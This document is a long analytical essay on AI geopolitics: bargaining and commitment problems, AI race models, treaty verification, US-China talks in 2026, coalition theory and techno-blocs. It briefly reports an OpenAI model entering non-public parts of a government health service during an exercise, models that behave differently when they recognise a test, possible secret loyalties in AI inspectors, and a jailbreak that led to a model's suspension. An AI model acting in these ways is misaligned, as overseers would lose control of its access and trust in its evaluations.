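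A decentralised regime gains most if defenders can repair software almost completely, because it can then share in protection that it could never afford alone. It gains much less if safety depends on expert staff. In May 2025 the NCSC expected a divide between organisations that keep up with AI-driven threats and those that don't, and small communities could easily fall behind. Moonshot's decision is mildly encouraging for such a regime, since it shows that a developer can make an open model somewhat safer without taking it away from its users. The worst outcome for the regime would be the discovery of a weapon that any resident could make and that its neighbours could not survive. Other states would then insist on inspecting the community's homes and laboratories, and it would lack the police to carry out the inspections itself or the army to keep those states out.

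## Whether rival regimes can make bargains and keep them

Governments that fear one another's weapons can negotiate instead of fighting. War destroys lives and wealth, so if two countries expect a war to leave each with half of a disputed territory, both would be better off splitting it now. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway.

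Fearon gave three possible reasons. Governments may misjudge each other because both have reasons to lie about their strength. They may want something they can't divide, though he thought this rarely causes wars, since one side can usually compensate the other. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a side that will be stronger later can't credibly promise now not to exploit its strength. Advanced AI could create a severe commitment problem because it might make one country much stronger than another within a few years.

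### Why a fair split can fall apart

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100 a year for three years. If they go to war, each side loses 10, and the winner takes everything for the years that remain. A has a 50% chance of winning this year, but new technology will then raise its chance to 90%.

If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning 300, so fighting is worth 150 minus the cost of 10, or 140. To keep the peace, A could let B have the whole 100 this year. But from next year B would have only a 10% chance of winning the remaining 200, so fighting would be worth 20 minus 10, or 10, and A would have no reason to give B more than that. B can therefore count on at most 110 from peace, so it fights. Both countries would prefer an even split of the 300, which would give each 150, but nobody can make A honour that split once A is strong.

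Peace is easier when power shifts less. Fighting now is worth 140 to B in every row of the table.

| A's chance of winning after the first year | What B could get by fighting later | The most A can credibly offer | What B does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70 | 170 | Accepts |
| 75% | 40 | 140 | Could do either |
| 90% | 10 | 110 | Fights now |

A's leaders may sincerely intend to share. B still has to ask what they or their successors will do when sharing is optional.

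Making the war a little more destructive would not prevent it. If it cost each side 20, B would still fight, because fighting would be worth 130 to B and A could credibly offer only 100. B would accept A's offer once the cost reached 50. A nuclear war would cost far more than anything the two sides could win, which may be one reason why the United States and China have gone through a large shift in power without fighting.

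A could also give B enough weapons, factories or chips to keep B's later chance of winning at 25% or more. B could then accept a deal without trusting A. Forethought's proposed consortium would work partly this way if its members outside the United States kept control of essential parts of the chip supply chain.

### What AI does to the bargain

Many promises between states hold because the two sides will have to deal with each other again. A government that breaks a trade agreement or starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. A country far enough ahead in AI might expect none, especially if it had weapons that its rivals did not know existed. A rival that foresaw this might attack before the leader got that far.

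The danger could begin well before anyone builds such weapons. A government that expects AI to neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act early, even if Fearon is right that AI could not do so.

Faster research also gives each government more to hide. A navy can sail an aircraft carrier past a rival's coast to prove its strength, but a country that demonstrates a new cyberweapon shows the rival which flaw to repair. A country may therefore be unable to prove that it has a real advantage, and its rivals can bluff about having one.

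Governments could compromise even on AI disputes that may look impossible to divide. If one government insists that nobody build superintelligence and another is determined to have it, a joint project or a fixed-length delay could give each part of what it wants.

Leaders might also fail to find a settlement even when one exists. They would have to understand unfamiliar weapons within months, under great stress, and perhaps accept arrangements without precedent. Some would hold out for better terms than they could get, and others would refuse any international control out of national pride. Leaders who expected AI to keep them in power might risk an unpopular war that others would avoid.

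Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China is a promise that would have to be kept in the later years of the example, when A is strong and B can do nothing if A breaks it. Votes, vetoes or chips handed over while the two countries are still roughly equal would be worth more to B. Many governments also value power for its own sake and might reject wealth that came without it.

A temporary pause in AI development has a similar weakness. If some countries kept developing AI in secret, or if everyone was ready to resume racing as soon as the pause ended, power could shift even more suddenly afterwards. A pause would help most if governments used it to agree on how to share control.

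### Two models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose sabotage even though their economies would grow most if they cooperated. Root then adds repeated rounds of play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from a breakthrough, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

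The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate, since each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. But the threat of punishment is a weak deterrent if a wonder weapon could leave the victim unable to respond.

Cooperation becomes possible only in Root's last version, which adds dangers that build up as the race goes on. These include misuse, AI that does not do what its developers intend, and the spread of dangerous systems to other groups. The two countries may then have reason to work together on nonproliferation.

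*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a shared danger does not slow a race once it has begun. In a simplified version of the argument, the first country to deploy AGI gains 100 if the AGI is safe, and the other country gains nothing. There is a 30% chance that the AGI instead causes a disaster in which each country loses 1,000.

A country that deploys first can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000, which is −230. A country that waits while its rival deploys can expect −300, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Both therefore rush to deploy, although each would be better off, at zero, if neither did. A worse disaster would not change this, because it would lower both figures equally. If the loss were 10,000, the figures would be −2,930 and −3,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70.

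The paper defines a "suicide region" as the conditions under which rational countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. The paper also predicts that "warning shots" (AI disasters that people survive) would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless of what anyone else does. Suppose instead that if one country waits, there is some chance that the other will wait too. In the example, waiting is the better choice once that chance is above 23%. If the loss from the disaster is 10,000, a chance of just over 2% is enough. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal when one country's restraint can influence the other's.

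In 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the earlier stage, when countries could still choose whether to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports their finding that cooperation could be stable if the expected harm from losing control of AGI was greater than the advantage of going first.

Restraint can also benefit a country that acts alone if each project adds to the danger, as in Root's last game. If two projects each add a separate 10% chance of a disaster in which every country loses 1,000, stopping one while the other continues cuts the total chance from 19% to 10%. This reduces each country's expected loss by 90. In the suicide region, by contrast, a country that stops alone does not reduce its expected loss.

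The assumption that the rival can't be stopped looks too strong for late 2026, since the two governments are talking and there is little sign that China is racing as hard as it can. It would be more realistic if each government believed the other was weeks from finishing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes two ways to eliminate the suicide region. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for damages, which with two players must equal the combined harm to both. The second is to make the winner share the prize, because a country gains little by going first if the runner-up does nearly as well. The paper adds that inspections could slow a race during development, but that one side might still break the agreement in the last stage and try to finish first. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation.

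Both remedies could work between companies that answer to the same courts, but between great powers they face the commitment problem again. No court can collect damages from a superpower, and A could not credibly promise to share the prize after winning.

### Peace between democracies

In 1795, the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. Established democracies have since almost never fought each other, a pattern that political scientists call the democratic peace. If democracy itself causes this pattern, a world of AI-equipped democracies would need the bargains described above much less.

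Critics have offered other explanations for the peace between democracies. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found no clear difference between democracies and other states before 1914, and attributed the later peace to common interests during the Cold War. Erik Gartzke credited capitalism, because rich countries with open markets gain little from conquest. Allan Dafoe re-examined Gartzke's statistics in 2011 and found that the democratic peace still held. In 2021, Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to account for the pattern.

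The pattern is therefore solid, but it applies only to pairs of democracies. Democracies have often fought authoritarian states and have sometimes attacked first, so the democratic peace may hold Amodei's coalition together without improving relations between the United States and China. The data cover only states, so they can't be used to predict how decentralised regimes would behave.

Researchers also disagree about which feature of democracy keeps the peace. If it is citizens' reluctance to approve wars they would have to fight, as Kant argued, the peace could weaken in countries that still hold elections but no longer need their citizens as soldiers.

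### When machines do the fighting

Wars with smaller losses are more dangerous when power is shifting. In the worked example, if each side would lose 60 in a war, B would accept the 100 that A could offer, because fighting would be worth only 90 to B. If robot soldiers cut each side's losses to 10, fighting would be worth 140 to B, and B would fight.

Voters notice their own soldiers' deaths more than most other harms of war. In 2011, American aircraft bombed Libya for longer than the law allows without approval from Congress. Barack Obama's administration argued that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", partly on the grounds that American forces were in little danger. With a robot army, a later president could make the same argument about a much larger war.

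Autonomous weapons would therefore remove a restraint that democracies have and many dictatorships lack, so the two would behave more alike. The effect would be greatest in wars against small countries and decentralised communities, which can do little harm to the attacker's population. A war with a nuclear power would still endanger voters at home, however few soldiers took part.

### Whose word is worth more

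Elected leaders may be more believable because voters can punish them for going back on their word. Fearon made this argument about threats in 1994 and called the punishment an audience cost. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz found that Americans thought worse of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises and found that leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit them to act, and that the public cared more about the outcome than about whether leaders kept their word.

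Many autocrats also answer to party colleagues or generals who can remove them. Jessica Weeks found that these autocrats' threats can be as credible as those of elected leaders. Threats from personal dictators whom nobody can remove are the least credible. AI that protected a ruler from his colleagues would therefore make foreigners less likely to believe him.

Evidence on promises, as opposed to threats, comes mainly from alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader came to power with the support of different social groups from the previous leader's, but that such changes made little difference in democracies.

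How steadily a country keeps its promises depends partly on whether it makes them in a form that outlasts the leader. In 2015, Barack Obama agreed to a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. American presidents have so far dealt with China on AI through statements that the next president could also drop.

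Autocrats can speak for their country for longer than elected leaders can, but no court or legislature could hold a successor to their promises. China promised in a 1984 treaty with Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for 50 years after the 1997 handover, but Beijing imposed a national security law on the city 23 years into that period.

Authoritarian and democratic states also tend to break agreements differently. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Democracies find it harder to hide a large violation because employees, journalists and legislators may expose it. Open withdrawal is less harmful than secret cheating, but notice helps only if it gives the other side enough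 time to catch up.

### Checking on the other side

The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, so other countries had to rely on the Soviet Union's word. Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, can work between very different regimes. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each destroyed a whole class of missiles while inspectors from the other country watched. For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

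AI models are files, so they are harder to count than missiles, but training the most capable ones takes many thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in large data centres should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, compare their snapshots with the developer's records, and repeat parts of the training to check that the records were true. If 1% of a centre's chips had taken part in a forbidden training run, a random check of 300 chips would miss it about 5% of the time.

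The calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about. Inspectors would never sample a hidden data centre, so the method also requires someone to track chips from the factory onwards, which smuggling makes harder.

Limits on how armies use AI are harder to verify than limits on training. Two drones may look identical even though only one waits for a person's approval before it fires. An army could let inspectors watch its drones wait for approval in peacetime, then remove that step with a software update on the first day of a war. Secure records of each approval might reveal the change afterwards, but few armies would show a rival how they choose their targets.

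AI inspectors might reduce the loss of secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect from thorough inspections. An AI could read everything at a laboratory, including its code, answer one agreed question, such as whether any training run had exceeded the limit, and then be deleted, whereas a human inspector would remember the code.

Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though. The country that built it might have trained it to leak secrets or overlook certain violations, and the country under inspection might tamper with it or feed it false records. The two countries could build it together from code that both had examined, run it on hardware that neither controlled alone, and test it with planted violations. These precautions might be enough for a modest agreement, but they would be a weak basis for one on which a country's survival depended, because developers cannot yet rule out secret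 loyalties in their models.

A bolder idea is to let an AI judge settle treaty disputes and impose penalties automatically. This could provide the enforcement that A and B lacked, but only if A could not override the judge after growing strong.

Agreements with authoritarian states are particularly hard to verify. Inspectors can visit the sites a government declares, but they often need tips to find the others, and informants in a closed country risk prison. Secrecy can also hurt a government that has disarmed. By 2003 Iraq no longer had chemical or biological weapons, but after years of obstructing inspectors it could not convince the United States, which invaded. American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had left others unsure whether Iraq had these weapons partly to deter Iran.

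Democracies restrict inspectors too. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether an AI treaty would contain the same exception, and whether it would cover private laboratories.

No inspectorate could visit everyone who runs an open-weight model. An agreement with dispersed actors can realistically cover only activities that need large or rare equipment, such as big data centres, chip factories and machines that make DNA. Within those limits, decentralised bodies could inspect one another without a higher authority. Argentina and Brazil have done this since 1991 through a joint agency, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. A federation of towns could copy this, but its members would still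 need a way to deal with a town that refused to let inspectors in.

### What China and the United States agreed in 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, US and Chinese officials held a first formal AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the steps as noteworthy to some analysts but no major breakthrough.

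The White House calls its dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI, but China's statements still refer to artificial intelligence. A more serious gap is that nobody explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

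In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials there might have taken it for an American attack. A quick warning could prevent a crisis, but only if the company told its government, the government considered the incident serious enough to report, and somebody in Beijing answered and believed the message. By 17 November, neither the American nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

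Specialists who discussed the talks at Brookings in October wanted to start small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents already in the news. Matt Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on loss of control and on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred working on standards and guidelines.

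This advice fits the bargaining example. A country that shares a testing method or warns a rival about an accident gives up little of its strength, so it does not have to trust the rival much. Such agreements are easy to keep because they barely change the balance of power, but for the same reason they do little to solve the commitment problem.

In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for broader talks between the two countries on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). American expectations for November were more practical. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct way to send alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and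 competition* (2026).

November's main public result came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the two governments described it differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military AI, shared tests or inspections.

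The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording leaves unclear which decisions need a human and what that human must do. He referred to "any military decisions", but he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second, narrower wording, a general could approve an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. "Involved" is just as vague, since it would cover the Israeli analysts who reportedly only glanced at Lavender's recommendations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in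 charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

The year's steps look different when sorted by what each one commits the two governments to do.

| Step in 2026 | What it contains | What it amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May, Beijing | The leaders discuss AI and order further talks | Talk |
| September, trade negotiations | Officials hold the first AI dialogue | Talk |
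| September, Washington | A further dialogue, an incident channel and a planned memorandum on military crises | Promises to communicate |
| November, Shenzhen, in China's account | A call to keep AI under human control | Talk |
| November, Shenzhen, in Bessent's account | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | A promise with no published means of checking it |

None of these steps is a verified limit on what either country may build or use, though they still have some value. An army that has publicly accepted human control may find it a little harder to buy weapons that operate without it, and officials who already know each other can sort out a false alarm faster. But if one side suspected the other of secretly automating its forces, it would have no agreed way to check.

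The United States has not accepted any limit on its lead either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent told the same interviewers that American laboratories must stay ahead, and that this competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right while the gap between the two countries stays small. But in the worked example, B's decision depends on how strong it expects A to become, and each new restriction gives China a reason to expect a larger gap.

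## How three sides and the countries between them form coalitions

When only two sides are in dispute, each has to deter, defeat or bargain with the other, but if there is a third side, each can also seek it as an ally. Even a weak third side can be valuable, because its support may decide who wins.

### Two against one

The sociologist Theodore Caplow set out a theory of three-sided contests in 1956. He assumed that each side wants to control as many of the others as it can, that a stronger side can control a weaker one, and that allies add their strengths. If A has a strength of 40, B has 35 and C has 25, any two of them can defeat the third by allying.

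*On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) expresses Caplow's reasoning mathematically. In this model, both members of the winning pair control the outsider, and the stronger member also controls its partner. The table shows each side's share of control.

| Who allies | A's share | B's share | C's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A and C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
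| B and C | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A gains equally from allying with B or C, but B gains twice as much from allying with C as with A. B therefore rejects A and seeks an alliance with C, which forces A to seek one with C too. C, the weakest side, ends up in whichever alliance forms. Caplow did not predict which partner C would choose, and wrote that the question "lies outside the scope of our present assumptions".

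C loses this advantage if A becomes stronger than B and C together, which would require A's strength to rise from 40 to more than 60. A would then not need an ally, because B and C could not stop it even if they united. A lead in AI that kept widening, as in Sytsma's model, could eventually make A that strong.

C may also have good reason to refuse both offers. If A and C eliminate B, A can then use its 40 to eliminate C, which has only 25. If C foresees this, it will prefer to keep all three sides in place. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied coalitions whose members can later turn on one another in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006). They found that under majority rule, coalitions of two almost never hold together, while coalitions of three can. They developed the idea further in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007), which is about societies where no institution can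 make promises binding. States face the same commitment problem.

### Whether three is less stable than two

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a world with three great powers is stable. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that a world with two is the most stable, and that three is unstable because two can easily gang up on the third and divide the spoils. In 1986 R. Harrison Wagner used a mathematical model to argue that three is the most stable number.

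Randall Schweller thought the coalitions three powers form depend on how strong each power is and what it wants. In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), he argued that the world before the Second World War had three leading powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany, with Britain, France, Italy and Japan in the second rank. Germany wanted to overturn the existing order, and Hitler hoped to conquer the Soviet Union before the United States was ready to fight.

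The alliances of that period partly fit both theories. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland, much as Waltz would expect. The pact lasted 22 months before Germany invaded its partner, the danger that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. The Soviet Union then fought alongside the United States and Britain, and that alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat. One war is too little evidence to tell whether three powers are generally less stable than two, but it suggests that a shared enemy can matter more than a shared form of government. Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Beijing suggests the same, since the United States was courting one communist power to put pressure on another.

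### How well the three regimes fit

Caplow's theory probably overstates the importance of a decentralised regime. The weakest side can decide the contest only if its strength is greater than the gap between the other two. Suppose democracies have a strength of 52, authoritarian states 44 and decentralised communities 4. If the communities backed the authoritarian states, democracies would still be stronger, by 52 to 48. If the two groups of states had 49 and 47, the same communities could decide which group was stronger. They would therefore matter most while the two kinds of state stayed nearly level in AI.

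Coalition partners' strengths also don't simply add up. In 2022 Ukraine's government called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", and people around the world attacked Russian websites. This helped, but it could not replace artillery. Many decentralised communities don't want to control anyone, so they may stay out of a contest that Caplow assumes everyone wants to win.

Shared liberties could still help C choose. Democracies and decentralised communities both have reasons to protect privacy and free speech from authoritarian states, and they have sometimes worked together. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the method behind Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is visiting which website. The State Department helped pay for Tor, partly because dissidents use it to get round censors. But documents leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency, part of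 the same government, was trying to break it.

Money causes similar conflicts. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, because North Korean hackers had used it. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year. China banned all cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, and no court there could have overruled the ban. A democracy is an unreliable ally for a decentralised community, though a better one than a state whose rulers control the courts.

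### When opposed states join forces

Authoritarian and democratic states might instead combine against actors that neither controls, as they have before. From 2008, warships from the United States, European countries, China, Russia, India and Iran patrolled the waters off Somalia against pirates. Officers from many of these navies, including China's, met in Bahrain to coordinate. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither wanted more countries to have them.

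Cooperation against terrorism was less successful. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously required every state to outlaw the financing of terrorism, but governments never agreed on what terrorism was. China used the label to justify repressing Uyghurs. In a joint campaign against dangerous uses of AI, each government could likewise label its own critics as threats.

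Rival states should find it easier to unite against a group when none of them benefits from it. Somali pirates were useful to none of the governments that fought them, but earlier European rulers had licensed privateers to rob one another's ships, and most gave up the practice only in 1856. Rival states should find it easiest to unite against a group that is trying to make a virus, since an epidemic could reach them all. They have less reason to unite against open-weight models or networks that evade censorship, because Chinese companies gain customers from the models and the United States gains an audience in China from the networks.

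### A partner with many voices

A decentralised regime is also weaker as an ally because its members can choose different sides. In Caplow's example, suppose C is a network and each member joins either A or B. B can now win only if it attracts more than 15 of C's 25. If the members divide evenly, A, the strongest side, stays ahead by 52.5 to 47.5.

A therefore does not need to win over the whole network. It can offer some members visas, contracts or legal protection, and winning over a little more than 10 of the 25 is enough to defeat the alliance between B and the rest. A government can also change sides, but its rival has to make the whole government an offer worth accepting.

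Allies also often have to act together on a particular day, and a network that decides by open vote may act late or reveal the plan. Having no leader makes the network hard for an enemy to destroy, since nobody can betray or surrender all of it at once, but it doesn't help a partner who needs to know how much support will arrive.

### Blocs built around companies

An AI company's chief executive can sign agreements for the whole firm. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth 2025, in *International Organization*) calls the leading AI companies "digital warlords". They decide who can use advanced AI and on what terms, though they do not rule territory. Nvidia supplies 92% of the specialised processors in data centres, and TSMC accounts for 65% of contract chipmakers' output worldwide.

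Weymouth argues that governments are dividing up the digital economy to regain control from these companies. International trade rules are little help because they were designed to restrain governments. Some governments act alone, with export controls, taxes or bans on foreign platforms. But no country has all the chips, energy, money and skilled people it needs, so governments also form "techno-blocs", in which companies and states make deals together. A country can belong to more than one bloc.

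The United States, China and the EU offer other countries different deals. The United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt American security standards and supply money and cheap energy in return for Nvidia's best chips. China sells cloud services, cables and government software in packages that often include surveillance tools, and one study counted 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The EU has few leading AI companies, so it offers companies that follow its rules access to its large market.

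The essay explains the form of these blocs better than it explains why they arose. American chip controls were mainly a response to China, and Nvidia opposed many of them. The Gulf deals are hard to see as a way of confronting American companies, because they gave those companies new customers and cheap power. Weymouth accepts, though, that governments may co-opt companies instead of restraining them. The G7 summit at Evian in June 2026 fits that part of the argument. According to the G7 Research Group, the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders in a working session for the first time, and they discussed access to the most advanced models.

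### Two offers to everyone else

In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and applications, with help from government lenders. His administration later launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the AI supply chain and reduce dependence on China. Experts at a June 2026 workshop doubted that Washington could carry out such a complex strategy. The memo of their discussion, published by the international studies institute Stanford FSI, describes the government lenders as difficult to use for this purpose. According to the memo, the quality of American technology is likely to attract more buyers than official programmes do, unless unpredictable policy drives them away.

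China's most attractive offer is its open-weight models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes them as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads over a year, slightly more than American ones. Microsoft estimated in early 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia.

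Neither set of figures shows that most countries are choosing China. Downloads do not measure how much people use a model, and leading American companies sell access to closed models that nobody can download. American services are restricted or unavailable in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, so people there had little choice.

A country can also accept part of each offer by running a Chinese model on American chips. Washington could then refuse to sell it new chips, but could not switch off the model.

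### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

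The order followed a report of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the technique was to ask the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

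G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but their summit produced no agreement on it. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", but that Europe needed to catch up (The National, 2026).

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter described by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. He also wrote publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

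Many Europeans saw the episode as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their AI. Reiners thinks they overreacted, and that US officials panicked about a jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other suitable tool. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to its own companies.

The evidence supports Reiners's view of the motive. Americans lost the models too, and nobody demanded anything from Europe in return for restoring them. But a hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it whatever the motive. Allies also learned that the president's officials could stop a service in one evening, without explaining themselves or going to court first. Two groups of European writers had already imagined such a cut-off. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published that month, set it in 2029, as Hendrix (2026) recalls in *The AI Sovereignty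 Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*. ECFR's *Get over your X* had set it in November 2026.

### How other governments responded

On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the cut-off strengthened an existing policy. One law in the package would steer sensitive public-sector AI and cloud work away from suppliers tied to countries outside the EU. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* objects that governments could lose the best AI where they need it most. In *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, Meyers (2026) finds that the package focuses more on reducing risks than on building on Europe's strengths.

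On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the EU joined Pax Silica. Its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that he did not get one. The EU received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American controls on chip exports, and it has since sought a closer partnership with Canada.

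Many governments are also building AI of their own, but most of these projects still depend on a foreign supplier.

| Country | What it is building | What it still needs from abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | Data centres and services from the French company Mistral | Emirati investment and Nvidia chips |
| Germany | AI for public services, hosted by the German company SAP | OpenAI's models |
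| United Arab Emirates | A very large computing campus in Abu Dhabi | Nvidia chips and American cloud operators |
| Saudi Arabia | Data centres run by the Saudi company Humain | Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | National models from competing groups of companies | Nvidia chips |

Few governments expect to make everything they need for AI themselves. The Stanford memo suggests that their goal is better described as "AI agency", the ability to make choices that suit their own interests. They try to secure access to foreign models while keeping a weaker one at home in case they lose that access. An older model is probably good enough for a tax office's translation service, but it may not be for a team defending the power grid against the newest hacking tools.

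### Whether middle powers change the rivalry

Middle powers could form a fourth position by building a "third stack", a set of models and hardware that neither the United States nor China controls. They would have to agree on standards and buy together. A shared bloc remains mostly an aspiration because each government may get a better deal by negotiating separately with Washington, the same difficulty the divided network faces in Caplow's example. The Stanford memo also warns that the United States might treat a third stack as a security threat and offer separate deals to break it up.

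They have some leverage, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market. But a country that cuts off supplies gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers, so the threat may work only once. This applies to the United States too. Its order lasted less than three weeks, but European officials now have a stronger argument for buying from someone else.

Middle powers might also ease the rivalry by making safety a condition of doing business, but so far they have shown little sign of this. According to the Stanford memo, their debates about AI sovereignty focus on dependence and exploitation and seldom cover cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI that escapes control. Their pressure can win them lower prices and better access, but it gives the two leading countries no reason to slow down. It may even intensify the rivalry, since each undecided country is a market the two can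 compete for.

The memo suggests that the United States could change this by guaranteeing other countries access to its best models if they accept safety and security commitments. Few governments now trust such a guarantee, and countries with nothing Washington wants could not enforce it.

Most middle powers are hedging for now. They are largely part of the American bloc because they depend on its chip supply, but open-weight models give them more freedom to choose their software. How long they can keep hedging depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. A government can refuse a bad offer and lose little if the lag stays at a few months, but if closed models pull far ahead, it will have to accept the supplier's terms or go without capabilities that its neighbours have.
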